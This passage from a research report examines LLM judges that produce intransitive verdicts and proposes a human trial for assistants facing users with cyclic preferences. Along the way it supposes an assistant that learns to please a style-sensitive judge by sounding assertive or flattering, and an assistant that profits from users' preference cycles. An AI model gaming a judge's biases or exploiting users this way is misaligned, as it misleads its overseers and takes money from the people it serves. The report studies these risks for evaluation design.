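Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers or conversations is better, and these models produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured these cycles on long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured them on a public dataset of model answers.

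| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | transitivity violations among three or more answers | GPT-4o 4.7%, Llama-4 12.2%, Gemini-2.5 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | cases where A beat B and B beat C, but A didn't beat C | Llama-3-70B 7.6%, Llama-3-8B 10.8% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | sets of four answers containing a cycle | GPT-5.2 5.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 8.2% |
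| Yu and colleagues | answers caught in a loop | Qwen2.5-Max 67.96% |

The rates aren't comparable, because the researchers counted different things. The last rate is high partly because one loop can include many answers, and partly because Yu and colleagues count ties as links in a loop. If a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, all three answers count as part of a loop, although A is a good choice. For comparison, a judge that picked winners at random would produce a loop in 25% of sets of three and in 62.5% of sets of four. All these judges are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may do better.

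Judges are likely to be least reliable on options like the renter's flats. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found more intransitive verdicts when the options were close in quality, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites studies linking such verdicts to smaller models and to complex or subjective tasks. A judge comparing conversations from the bench could prefer asking to following, following to correcting, and correcting to asking, which would give the developer a second cycle to resolve.

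Judges also respond to style. When Tripathi and colleagues made rejected answers more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts, the judge's verdict flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. An assistant trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to announce a correction confidently instead of explaining it. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons, and forced choices between equal answers can create cycles.

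The judge was more consistent when it scored each answer separately, with only 9% of its verdicts flipping. But separate scores can't represent a cycle, so a judge that used them would reward the assistant that corrects and give no credit for noticing the cycle.

Trying to train the cycles out of a judge can also make it less accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several sets of instructions on one judge. The set that gave the fewest cycles (2.3%) also gave the lowest accuracy (76.8%), while a set that gave 6.7% cycles was 85.7% accurate. With the fewest-cycles set, the judge was more cautious and called more ties, so it had fewer verdicts that could conflict.

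Most of the bench's measures don't require a judge. A program can count fees, outcomes, false alarms and questions directly from the record of each session. Only the fifth measure requires an opinion, which has to come from the user.

### What a trial with people would add

Simulated users can show that an assistant loses money or that its choices depend on the order of the options. They can't show how many real users have cyclic preferences, whether those users would change their choices when asked, or how soon they would tire of the questions, because the developer has to program those answers into the simulation. If the simulated renter always welcomes a question, an assistant that asks questions will do well in the test whether or not real renters would welcome them.

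A trial could randomly assign people to an assistant that follows their choices, one that asks about conflicts, or one that corrects them openly. A month later, the researchers would show each person the original options again, in random order, and ask which they would choose now. The question shouldn't mention what they chose before or whether they were consistent, since people may defend a decision because they made it. The trial would also need a fourth group who choose once from the full list, because some people will change their minds whatever the assistant does.

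Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 70% of the people in one group still stand by the result after a month, and 80% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 290 people with cyclic preferences in each group, or about 1,170 across the four. If a quarter of participants have cyclic preferences, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 people. If only 5% do, they would need more than 23,000. Choices of lunch or route to work would be more practical to study than choices of flat, because researchers could observe many choices by each person, though the results might not carry over to a decision people make once every few years.

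Researchers shouldn't test the assistant that profits from cycles with real money. They could test it with play money, as long as they tell the participants afterwards what it did and how the order of the offers affected their choices.
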